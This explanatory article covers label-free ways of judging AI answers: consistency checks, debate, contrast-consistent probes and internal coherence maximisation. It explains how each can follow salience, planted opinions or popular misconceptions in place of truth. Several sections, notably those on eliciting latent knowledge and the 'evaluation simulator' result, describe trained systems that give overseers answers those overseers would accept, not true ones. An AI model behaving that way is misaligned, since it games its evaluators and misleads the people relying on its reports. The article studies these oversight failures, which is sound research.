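# How label-free oversight signals mistake salience or consensus for truth

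## Judging answers when there is no answer key

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions. To test one, developers usually gather questions whose answers they already know and count how often the model gets them right. The known answers are called labels, and a set of them is an answer key. A label-free signal is a weaker measure of whether an AI system's answer is right, but people can compute it without knowing any correct answers.

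Many questions that people now ask these models have no answer key. Researchers have proposed judging answers by other signals: whether the model gives the same answer every time, whether its answers are logically consistent, which side wins when two models argue, and what a small classifier detects in the model's internal state. Each of these signals can track something other than truth, such as a popular belief or a striking feature of the text, and there is no answer key to expose the mistake.

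### Why the key is missing

Some questions have an answer that no available person can check. A company might receive a forty-page confidentiality agreement and ask a model whether it lets them copy the other side's confidential documents. The agreement may settle the matter, with a permission on page 3 and an exception on page 31, but nobody in the company has the training or the time to work it out. Chess is a purer example. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) pointed out that engines play so far above human level that people can see who won a game but cannot tell whether a single move was right.

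Adding reviewers does not always help. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree, from "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria. Its main concern is the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so that reviewers repeatedly approve the same wrong answers without noticing the errors.

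Other answers only become available later. In 2023, nobody could mark a forecast of who would win the 2026 World Cup. Similarly, whether a contract clause is void ultimately depends on a court. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes the instructions behind one dataset of contract clauses, which told labellers to mark a clause "potentially void" if they thought a consumer living in Germany could successfully challenge it. The labels in this answer key are therefore forecasts of whether a challenge would succeed.

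A single outcome rarely shows that a forecaster is unreliable, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Errors become clear only over many forecasts, when events rated at 70% happen much more or less often than that, and by then people have already acted on the forecasts. Some predictions can never be checked. Fluri and colleagues note that if a court jails a suspect because a model predicts another crime, nobody can verify the prediction.

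People dispute whether moral and political questions have one right answer, and the same can happen with questions about contract language. In the American case *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the question was whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a model that answered such a question with an unqualified yes under some prompts and an unqualified no under others, giving a tidy explanation each time.

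Using experts does not always solve the problem, because they can disagree too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports on specialists who rated AI responses about mental health after a 90-minute session meant to align their standards. On one criterion, one rater gave 92% of the responses a 2, while another spread scores across 3, 4 and 5. The paper attributes the gap to a disagreement over what an AI must disclaim, and warns that forcing the raters to agree would produce a false consensus.

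Without an answer key, failure means giving a confident verdict where an honest summary would report a dispute, rather than giving a false answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that the label-free methods they tried were about as confident on normative political claims as on school mathematics.

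People can sometimes avoid the dispute by changing the question. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts suggesting a poll of 100 ordinary speakers to settle what a word ordinarily means. A poll would provide an answer key, because consensus is by definition the answer to that question. The company could not use a poll to find out whether page 31 overrides page 3.

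### Four signals for one clause

The simplest signal is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Its answers can differ because of sampling. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the company asks about copying ten times and gets nine yeses and one no, the model's self-agreement is 90%. People who use this signal hope that a model will answer less consistently when it is guessing.

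One can check consistency by asking related questions and looking for contradictory answers. The company could also ask whether it is true that the agreement does *not* let it copy the documents. Two yeses would prove that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one. Such contradictions have been common. Purushothama and colleagues gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios in nine phrasings each, including negated questions and reversed answer options. In 2,061 of the 2,070 pairings of model and scenario, the model gave each verdict at least once across the nine phrasings. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, GPT-4 was the strongest, and some of the phrasings would confuse a human reader. Even without the four most troublesome phrasings, the verdicts were unanimous for only a third of the items.

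In a debate, one model argues that the agreement permits copying and another argues that it does not. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and may not have read all forty pages. The judge picks the winner, and that verdict is the signal. The idea is that a flaw is easier to see once an opponent has pointed it out.

The last approach examines the model's internal state. While processing a text, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. To train a probe without labels, researchers can write the copying question twice, once followed by Yes and once by No. The two versions form a contrast pair, and a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains the probe to give them confident and opposite scores. If the model's internal state represents the exception on page 31, a probe might detect it even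 when the written answer doesn't account for it.

All of these measurements rely on what models output or represent, so anything that produces the same pattern as truth will pass. Suppose that nearly every confidentiality agreement in a model's training data allows copying, but this one does not. Asked whether copying is allowed, the model might answer yes ten times out of ten, and no to the negated question. The debater arguing for yes could use the familiar reading to persuade a judge who has seen the same kind of agreement. The probe could find two opposite scores. All four signals would then support the wrong answer, and the company would breach its contract by acting on it.

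The risk grows when developers train a model on such a signal. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether or not they are correct. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval leaves mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. There is no obvious reason why an automatic score would avoid the same effect.

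### What the model knows and what a human would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave the worry its best-known form. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor, trained on past footage, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people pick the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans look good because they tamper with the camera. The predictor must in some sense register the tampering, or it could not forecast the doctored footage correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting that information out of the predictor.

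The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and to train it on scenes simple enough that people are sure of the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce, although they thought it plausible at first sight that honesty would carry over to the hard scenes, since the predictor already models what happened. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms, while the "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude.

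On the simple scenes the two give identical answers, so the training data give no reason to prefer one over the other. If the people labelling the scenes make mistakes, training favours the simulator, which copies the mistakes. Similarly, a reporter trained on short contracts that a lawyer has checked might learn either what a contract permits or what a lawyer would think it permits after reading it, because the two rarely differ when the contract is short.

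Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising a reporter whose answers are inconsistent across different inputs, which is close to a label-free signal. They objected that a bad reporter could learn to play the "look consistent game". They suspected that some way to cheat always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, but they called this argument far from watertight. They also confined themselves to unambiguous questions about the physical world, so their work covers questions that have an answer nobody can check, but not disputed questions.

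Part of the argument now has a proof. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, separate two properties that are easy to run together. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the system itself treats as most probable. They then model an evaluator that rewards answers according to its own best guess, and a system capable enough to earn the best achievable reward in every situation. Two results follow:

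- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every such system ends up as an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answers the evaluator would accept.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that is indifferent between equally capable systems may still produce the simulator.

In the example for the second result, a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. The model could have learned to predict whether the code works or whether the engineer would approve it. These predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

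The theorem shows only that things "may" go wrong. It rules out a guarantee but doesn't give a probability of failure. It also covers only training that depends on behaviour, which is one reason to be interested in probes. But the evaluator need not be a person, which is why Friedl and colleagues chose the broader name. A debate judge or a consistency score used as a reward raises the same worry.

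### Testing a signal against a hidden key

Researchers can measure how often a signal is wrong by testing it on questions with known answers. In this hidden-key test, they compute the signal without looking at the labels, then score it against them.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in effect ran such a test in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, using contracts much like the company's. They gave four models one statement about each of 93 real contracts and asked whether the contract supports, contradicts or does not mention it. Each model answered twelve times, with the request laid out in four ways. One of the models, Jev, is a cheap system that chooses among fixed answer options.

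| Model | Statements with twelve identical answers | Of these, wrong | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 84 of 93 | 17 | 79.8% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 77 of 93 | 11 | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72 of 93 | 8 | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 of 93 | 6 | 92.1% |

Jev agreed with itself most often, but its agreement was the least reliable sign of a correct answer. In thirteen of its seventeen unanimous errors, the contract did not address the statement at all, yet Jev gave the same definite answer all twelve times. The sample is small and the gaps between models are uncertain, but the pattern is not confined to cheap systems. In a smaller round with 30 contracts, GPT-6-Astra gave the same label every time on 28 statements. Six of those labels were wrong, but to a user without the answer key, all 28 would look equally reliable.

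Signals that give a graded score need a different measure, usually AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a signal can do well on it while users still don't know what score is high enough to trust.

Nearly all the evidence of this kind comes from mathematics problems, quizzes and exams because these have answer keys, which also makes them unrepresentative. Canavan and colleagues list three features of the standard datasets that make a method look better than it is: no other feature of the text stands out to the model more than truth, right and wrong examples are balanced in number, and every item has a definite answer. Real contracts guarantee none of these. Boilerplate may stand out more than meaning, forbidden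 clauses may be rare, and some wording is ambiguous. Canavan and colleagues built harder datasets to test this, and no method did reliably well on them. They warn that in real use, without labels, a method's inadequacy could go unnoticed until it fails badly.

Labels can also leak into the test. A probe trained without labels separates statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Canavan and colleagues chose the orientation that gave the higher AUROC, and they chose which layer to read based on its results on a labelled mathematics set. These choices are reasonable for comparing methods, but the company with its confidentiality agreement could make neither of them.

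Answer keys often rest on agreement between experts, which *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) puts at about 80% for MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbot answers. When the experts share a mistake, a signal that repeats it scores higher than one that gives the correct answer. A hidden-key test can detect a signal that follows the consensus of models, but it is much less likely to detect one that follows the consensus of the people who wrote the key.

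## Probes trained to give opposite answers to opposite statements

Of the four signals, only a probe does not depend on what a model writes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, saw this independence as a way around human error. A model that learns to imitate people or please raters may write falsehoods, but it might still represent the truth internally, because truth is useful for predicting text. Burns and colleagues designed CCS to look for that representation using the fact that if a statement is true, its negation is false.

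### How the method works

The researchers turn each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into a contrast pair of texts, with x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". They run the model on both and record its activations at the end of each.

The activations for x⁺ and x⁻ should differ because the last word differs and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the last word, the researchers average the activations of all the Yes texts and subtract that average from each one. They then do the same for the No texts.

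The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output always lies between 0 and 1. The output p(x) is supposed to be the probability that text x is true. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce a number called the loss. For each pair, the loss is the sum of two terms:

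- **Consistency:** [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]², which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1.
- **Confidence:** min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}², which is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0.

Both terms are necessary. With only the consistency term, a probe could reach zero loss by assigning 0.5 to every statement, and with only the confidence term, it could do so by assigning 0 to every statement. The trained probe's answer to a question is Yes if the average of its two estimates of the probability of Yes, ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))], is above 0.5.

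Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, story endings and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any general lean towards one answer, gave 67.2%. A similar probe trained with labels, which they treated as a ceiling, reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between direct questioning and the ceiling. The models are tiny by current standards, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but at the time it was not obvious that a method using unlabelled activations could beat guessing.

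Burns and colleagues tried to mislead models by putting a list of absurd answers before each question, including the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This seemed to show that the probe could recover the truth from a misled model, but they also found that a list of correct answers had much the same effect on the model. The absurd list may therefore have lowered the model's accuracy just because it was unusual input.

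### Any yes-or-no feature can reach the lowest loss

The case for CCS rested on the idea that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency rule. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) gave a short proof that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the rule perfectly.

Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. It could be the correct answer, or whether the question contains the letter k. Now define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, and put these values into the loss:

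- Consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
- Confidence: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because h is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers is always 0.

Both terms are squares and can't be negative, so the lowest possible loss is zero. The averaged prediction is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, so the probe answers every question according to the rule. For ten questions there are 1,024 such rules, and each has a probe with zero loss, but only one rule gives the correct answer to every question. The loss can't single out that rule because it constrains the probe's outputs only within each pair, not across questions.

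A real probe never quite reaches 0 or 1 because of the sigmoid, but the problem remains. Suppose the task is to classify film reviews, so that x⁺ is a review labelled "positive" and x⁻ is the same review labelled "negative", and someone has added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of both texts. Compare a probe that tracks the review's sentiment with one that tracks the added word:

| Review | Added word | Sentiment probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Word probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Loss of either probe |
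|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Positive | Shed | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| Negative | Banana | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Negative | Shed | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.0001 |

The consistency term is zero in every row because 0.99 and 0.01 add up to 1, and the confidence term is always 0.01². The two probes therefore have the same loss, even though the sentiment probe classifies all four reviews correctly and the word probe only two.

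A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. Any probe can be altered to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the alteration replaces each of its two outputs with one minus its value. For example, outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, and both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1. Farquhar and colleagues had to correct the loss's confidence term for the theorem to hold, because the original term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1.

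Low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which builds on CCS, still says one can interpret the probe's output p(x) as "the model's internal estimate of the truth". That interpretation might be correct for a particular probe, but it needs evidence other than the loss.

The theorems show that bad probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a weighted sum of activations can express them or that training will find them. CCS could still work if truth happens to be the feature that linear probes pick up most easily. Whether it is depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, so only experiments can settle it.

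### Which side means "true"

Swapping "true" and "false" throughout also leaves the corrected loss unchanged. A probe could therefore separate true from false statements perfectly yet give 0.99 to all the false ones. Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring the predictions both ways on the test set and keeping the higher accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues used labels for the same purpose.

This inflates the published accuracies only a little. On a test set of 400 questions, a classifier that guessed at random would average about 52% instead of 50%. The choice matters much more for the company with the confidentiality agreement, which has no labels to base it on.

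In an appendix, Burns and colleagues suggested a way to find the true side without labels. Take two statements that the probe puts on opposite sides. If one is true and the other false, joining them with "and" produces a false statement, so whichever side the probe puts the joint statement on must be the false side. This works only if the model represents the truth of compound sentences, which is plausible for some models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes with labels on simple statements and found that, in Llama-3.1-8B, these probes did better than chance on "and" and "or" sentences.

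But the procedure assumes that the two sides are truth and falsehood. If the probe has instead found what some person believes, that person would also reject the joint statement, so the test would identify the side that the person believes.

### Planted words and planted opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested what probes find in practice by planting a distracting feature in the text. They mainly used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and repeated the experiments on two smaller models. They trained CCS from 50 random starts and compared it with two simpler methods that also work on the difference between the two halves of each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most and splits the examples at zero. K-means sorts the differences into two clusters.

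The first distraction, shown in the table above, was an extra word added to each film review, "Banana" in half of them and "Shed" in the other half. All three methods classified sentiment well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, when it was added. PCA and k-means mostly separated Banana from Shed instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. On a dataset of encyclopedia topics, however, PCA and k-means still did well, while CCS found the right answer from some random starts and the planted word from others. A model with extra training to follow instructions was also more resistant to the distraction.

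Real data is unlikely to end in "Banana", so the next experiment added an opinion to the prompt instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then stated that she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the actual sentiment poorly. The instruction-trained model showed a similar pattern only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion five times.

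The text contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's view and once as the label, and the probes may only detect whether the two words match. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this explanation fits the results as well as the idea that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

In another experiment, the task was to choose the topic of a short text. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she was an anti-capitalist who avoided the word, but it did not include her opinion on the passage being tested. Half of the test passages were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, although they differed from the others only in their random starting weights. They were accurate on the remaining topics, so they had not failed to learn the task. PCA and k-means stayed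 accurate on companies too.

This result is closest to the case that matters, where a probe tracks what somebody would say instead of what is true, but it also has the weakest evidence. The two smaller models did not show the pattern. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) could not reproduce it on three other models, where CCS remained accurate. The paper did reproduce the random-word result on Mistral-7B, where CCS scored 53%. Alice's stated opinion lowered CCS to 56% on the same model, but most of the probes were inaccurate, and few had switched to predicting her opinion.

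Burns and colleagues kept the lowest-loss probe from ten random starts, whereas Farquhar and colleagues reported all fifty of theirs, which could include probes that a user would have discarded. This is a weak objection to Farquhar and colleagues' results because, by the theorems, a probe for the planted feature can have a loss as low as a probe for the truth. In the stated-opinion experiment on film reviews, the CCS probes also no longer split into a group that worked and a group that did not.

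In their last experiment, Farquhar and colleagues planted no distracting feature in the prompts. Instead, they varied the instructions given with questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset designed to attract common misconceptions. In some prompts they just asked whether an answer was true. In others they first told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid popular myths, sometimes also attributing the answers to a Professor Smith. The longer instructions produced noticeably better probes on Chinchilla, but the effect was less consistent on the other models.

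The longer instructions made it easier for methods without labels to find information that was equally available under the plain prompt. When Laurito and colleagues ran a similar comparison on another set of claims, a probe trained with labels scored 81% under all three prompts. PCA scored 66% with the plain prompt and 79% with either of the longer ones, and CCS went from 66% to 73% and 76%. The labelled probe's constant score is evidence against another explanation, that the longer instructions made the model think about truth in the first place. That explanation would fit a warning from Burns and colleagues that CCS only works if a model is actively evaluating whether the text is true.

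### Why the most prominent feature wins

It is puzzling that the probe can detect the random word, because both halves of a pair end in that word and the probe must give them opposite scores.

Laurito and colleagues' explanation is easiest to follow with plus and minus signs. Let L be +1 if the label is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". Let S be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let W be +1 for Banana and −1 for Shed. The labelled text is true when the label matches the review, which is when L × S = +1. Suppose the model also represents the product L × W. Laurito and colleagues cite evidence that models do represent such combinations, though it is not obvious why they would.

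Subtracting the average removes L, because L is always +1 among the texts labelled "positive". It leaves L × W unchanged, because in these texts L × W equals W, which is +1 half of the time and −1 the other half, so its average is zero. The same is true of L × S. Both products also change sign when the label changes, as the consistency term requires. The combination of the word and the label therefore passes in the same way that truth does, although the word alone would not.

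When several features pass, the more prominent one has an advantage. Let X and Y be the positions of the two halves of a pair along some direction in the activations. Both average zero after the subtraction, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY),

where E means the average over all pairs. The squared terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which produces confident outputs. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which produces consistent ones. A direction with high variance therefore tends to have low CCS loss, and the direction with the highest variance is what PCA finds.

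This would explain why the two methods behave so similarly. In the original experiments, PCA scored 70.1% and CCS scored 71.2%. Farquhar and colleagues also found that, in every case they tried, the two methods gave the same answer more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. For example, two independent methods that were each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of questions, since both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. The higher agreement does not prove that the methods find the same feature, because two unrelated methods might also get the same hard questions wrong.

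Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested this more directly by removing one term of the loss at a time. On five datasets where CCS worked well (87% to 100% accuracy), training with only the confidence term still gave 81% to 100%. Training with only the consistency term, which was meant to capture the logic of truth, gave 60% to 70%. Their explanation is that a probe can satisfy the consistency term trivially by using a direction along which the activations hardly vary. Every output is then close to 0.5, so the outputs for two opposite statements add up to about 1, as the term requires.

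The consistency term is still useful. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop that ended each text, PCA's accuracy fell to between 51% and 56% on three of their datasets, while the typical CCS probe's stayed between 92% and 98%. For statements about which country a city is in, the direction with the second-highest variance predicted truth with 97% accuracy, but plain PCA uses only the direction with the highest. Consistency can rule out a prominent direction that doesn't reverse when the answer is reversed, but it can't distinguish truth from another feature that does reverse.

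### How many truth-like features are there?

Collin Burns, first author of the CCS paper, argued in 2022 that this problem might not defeat the method. He reasoned that representing whether a statement is true, and whether people would call it true, helps a model predict text, while working out what Bill Gates thinks of every statement would help little. If only a few features resemble truth, researchers could find one with CCS, search for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until they had a short list. They would then need only a little extra information to pick the right one.

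Burns also suggested that this information could come from questions no human can answer. On these questions, a probe for human opinion should give probabilities near 50%, while a probe for the model's own judgement should give probabilities near 0% or 100% if the model knows the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Text on the internet comes from people with different politics, cultures and superstitions, and representing what each group believes helps a language model predict what its members will write. These beliefs follow the same consistency rules as knowledge. A believer in astrology who accepts a claim will reject its negation, so adding further logical requirements would not necessarily remove the astrologer's beliefs from the list. Farquhar and colleagues also note that Fabien Roger had built several different probes, all with low loss and high accuracy.

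It matters whether a model represents all these beliefs whenever it reads a statement or only when the prompt calls for them. The experiments with Alice show that a probe can track a planted opinion instead of the truth, but because the prompt introduced her, they don't show how many opinions a model represents when the prompt doesn't introduce any.

Burns's test for picking out human opinion relies on people being unsure when they don't know the answer, but they are often sure and wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes the same problem in models, which inherit common misconceptions and assert them with high confidence. It reports that probes trained to predict a model's uncertainty failed to separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones. A probe that had found the popular but wrong reading of the company's contract would not hover around 50%, so Burns's test would miss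 it.

### Attempts at repair

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distracting features before training the probe. They average the activations of the two halves of each pair. This cancels anything that reverses with the label, including truth, and keeps what the halves share, such as the added word. They then use a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar averages, and subtract the mean activations within each group. In the Banana group, L × W is +1 for every text labelled "positive", so the subtraction removes it. L × S still averages about zero, so it remains.

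The table gives their results for film reviews on Mistral-7B:

| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with clustering | 77% | 77% |
| PCA | 51% | 68% |
| PCA with clustering | 81% | 69% |
| Probe trained with labels | 94% | 85% |

The method greatly improves CCS and needs neither labels nor a list of suspected distractions. It did not change the effect of prompt wording, where there was no planted feature to remove. It also assumes that the pair averages carry no information about the answer. If the algorithm put favourable reviews in one group and unfavourable ones in another, L × S would be constant among the "positive" texts in each group, and the subtraction would remove the information about truth. Laurito and colleagues say that the assumption seems to hold in practice but needs more study.

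The problem persists in newer models. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and PCA probes on Llama 3.1 predicted the political leaning of statements better than their factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Cluster normalisation did not change the study's overall conclusions.

More capable models may represent truth more consistently. Bao and colleagues trained probes with labels on plain statements and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. The probes did better than chance on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-70B. Beating chance is a low bar. Because these probes had labels, the result shows that a suitable direction exists in the stronger model, but not that CCS would find it. A stronger model may also be better at representing what other people believe.

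Schouten and Bloem instead tried to show users when a dataset contains more than one candidate. They replaced CCS's training procedure with an eigenproblem, a standard calculation that returns a ranked set of directions. In the version they mainly used, each direction's value is found by multiplying the positions of x⁺ and x⁻ along it for each pair, summing the products over all pairs, and doubling the total. The value is strongly negative when the two halves of the pairs lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. The calculation gives the same result every time, so accuracy no longer depends on a lucky random start. On one dataset of sentence pairs, CCS's accuracy had ranged from 49% to 90% across 30 random starts, and the new calculation's was 82%.

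The values also provide a diagnostic that needs no labels. If one direction stands out, the pairs probably differ in one main respect. If two stand out, or the values decline gradually, the data contain other contrasts. CCS was unreliable on the datasets where this happened.

One such dataset, COPA, asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. CCS averaged 59% accuracy on it, and two directions stood out. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples at the two ends of the top direction and found that it separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. For example, after a host serves dinner, "His guests went hungry" was at one end and "His guests were gracious" was at the other. The next direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS probe.

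A single outstanding direction would not be enough to reassure the company, because a planted word or a popular misreading could also produce one. To find out what a direction represented, someone had to read the examples and recognise the pattern, which is easy when they are about hungry dinner guests but harder when they are forty pages of contract language.

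## Choosing the set of labels that fits together best

The CCS loss compares the two halves of each contrast pair but never compares one question with another, so any yes-or-no rule can satisfy it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that does compare questions, called internal coherence maximization (ICM). ICM labels a collection of claims True or False, searching for the labels that are easiest to predict from one another.

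ICM uses a pretrained model, which has been trained only to predict text. The method produces pseudo-labels, which developers treat as correct and either use to train the model or put in its prompt as examples. Training on a model's majority answer also uses pseudo-labels, but chooses the label for each question separately. Wen and colleagues expected that a model that already has a concept such as mathematical correctness would predict labels based on that concept more easily than a mix of right and wrong ones.

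### How ICM scores and searches

A set of labelled claims D gets the score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is the mutual predictability. To compute it, the software hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability the model assigns to the hidden label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. The logarithm is zero when the probability is 1 and negative otherwise, so the best possible total is zero.

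I(D) counts contradictions, using simple rules that the researchers supply. For example, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be correct, and reply A can't be better than reply B while B is better than A. Without such rules, ICM could label every claim True, which would make every label easy to predict. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts, and Wen and colleagues started α at 50.

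A collection of 2,560 claims has 2^2,560 possible labellings, far too many to try, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts another one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the best.
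4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount Δ, keep the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

The last step comes from simulated annealing, a search technique modelled on the slow cooling of metal. If a change lowers the score by 5, the search keeps it 61% of the time at a temperature of 10, but only 0.7% at a temperature of 1. Keeping some of these changes lets the search move away from a poor start. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong in a test on common misconceptions, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

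### Two labellings with the same score

Neither part of the score refers to the truth, so a false set of labels can do as well as a true one. Consider four claims:

1. Bats are blind.
2. Bats can see.
3. Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.
4. Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis.

Claims 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do claims 3 and 4. The evidence supports claims 2 and 4, but many people believe 1 and 3. Suppose that a model sees three labels that follow the evidence and gives a 90% probability to the fourth following it too. Suppose also that three labels that follow popular belief make it equally sure that the fourth will do the same. The table uses these invented probabilities, along with two more for labellings that follow neither pattern:

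| Labelling | Claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Popular belief | True, False, True, False | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Mixed | False, True, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| All True | True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

P(D) in the first row is 4 × ln 0.9, and multiplying it by 50 gives the score. The mixed labelling scores low because its labels for the bat claims fit one pattern and its labels for the knuckle claims fit the other. ICM can therefore reject a mixed labelling, but its score doesn't favour the pattern that matches the evidence over the one that matches the popular belief. If the model gave each label in the popular pattern a probability of 92%, that labelling would have the highest score, at −16.7.

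The last row scores best, even though the formula counts each of its two contradictory pairs twice, once in each order. This result depends on the invented numbers, but Wen and colleagues had the same problem in practice. Maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so they added the separate repair in step 3. When they removed the consistency rules in a test that compared chatbot replies, they almost always ended up with the same label on everything.

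### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues ran hidden-key tests on Llama 3.1 models. The table compares accuracy with ICM's labels to accuracy with labels from an answer key or from people:

| Question | CCS | ICM | Key or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question correct? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
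| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

ICM came within about a point of the answer key on the first three questions. It beat CCS by at least ten points wherever they tried both, even though they used labels to choose the best layer and orientation for CCS. On the blog posts, it far outperformed the five people they hired, whose accuracy was about 60%. ICM is intended for cases like this, where a model can do something its human supervisors can't.

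The result for chatbot replies is harder to interpret. The human training labels came from one person per pair of replies, while the test labels were the majority vote of four people. ICM may have beaten the human labels because it was better at predicting the majority, which is useful for building a popular chatbot but isn't evidence about truth.

To check whether the labels' accuracy alone explained the results, Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Prompts with the corrupted labels worked substantially worse. A model apparently learns more from mistakes that fit a pattern it recognises than from the same number of random ones. That helps if the pattern is close to the truth, but a consistent misconception would presumably be easy to learn for the same reason.

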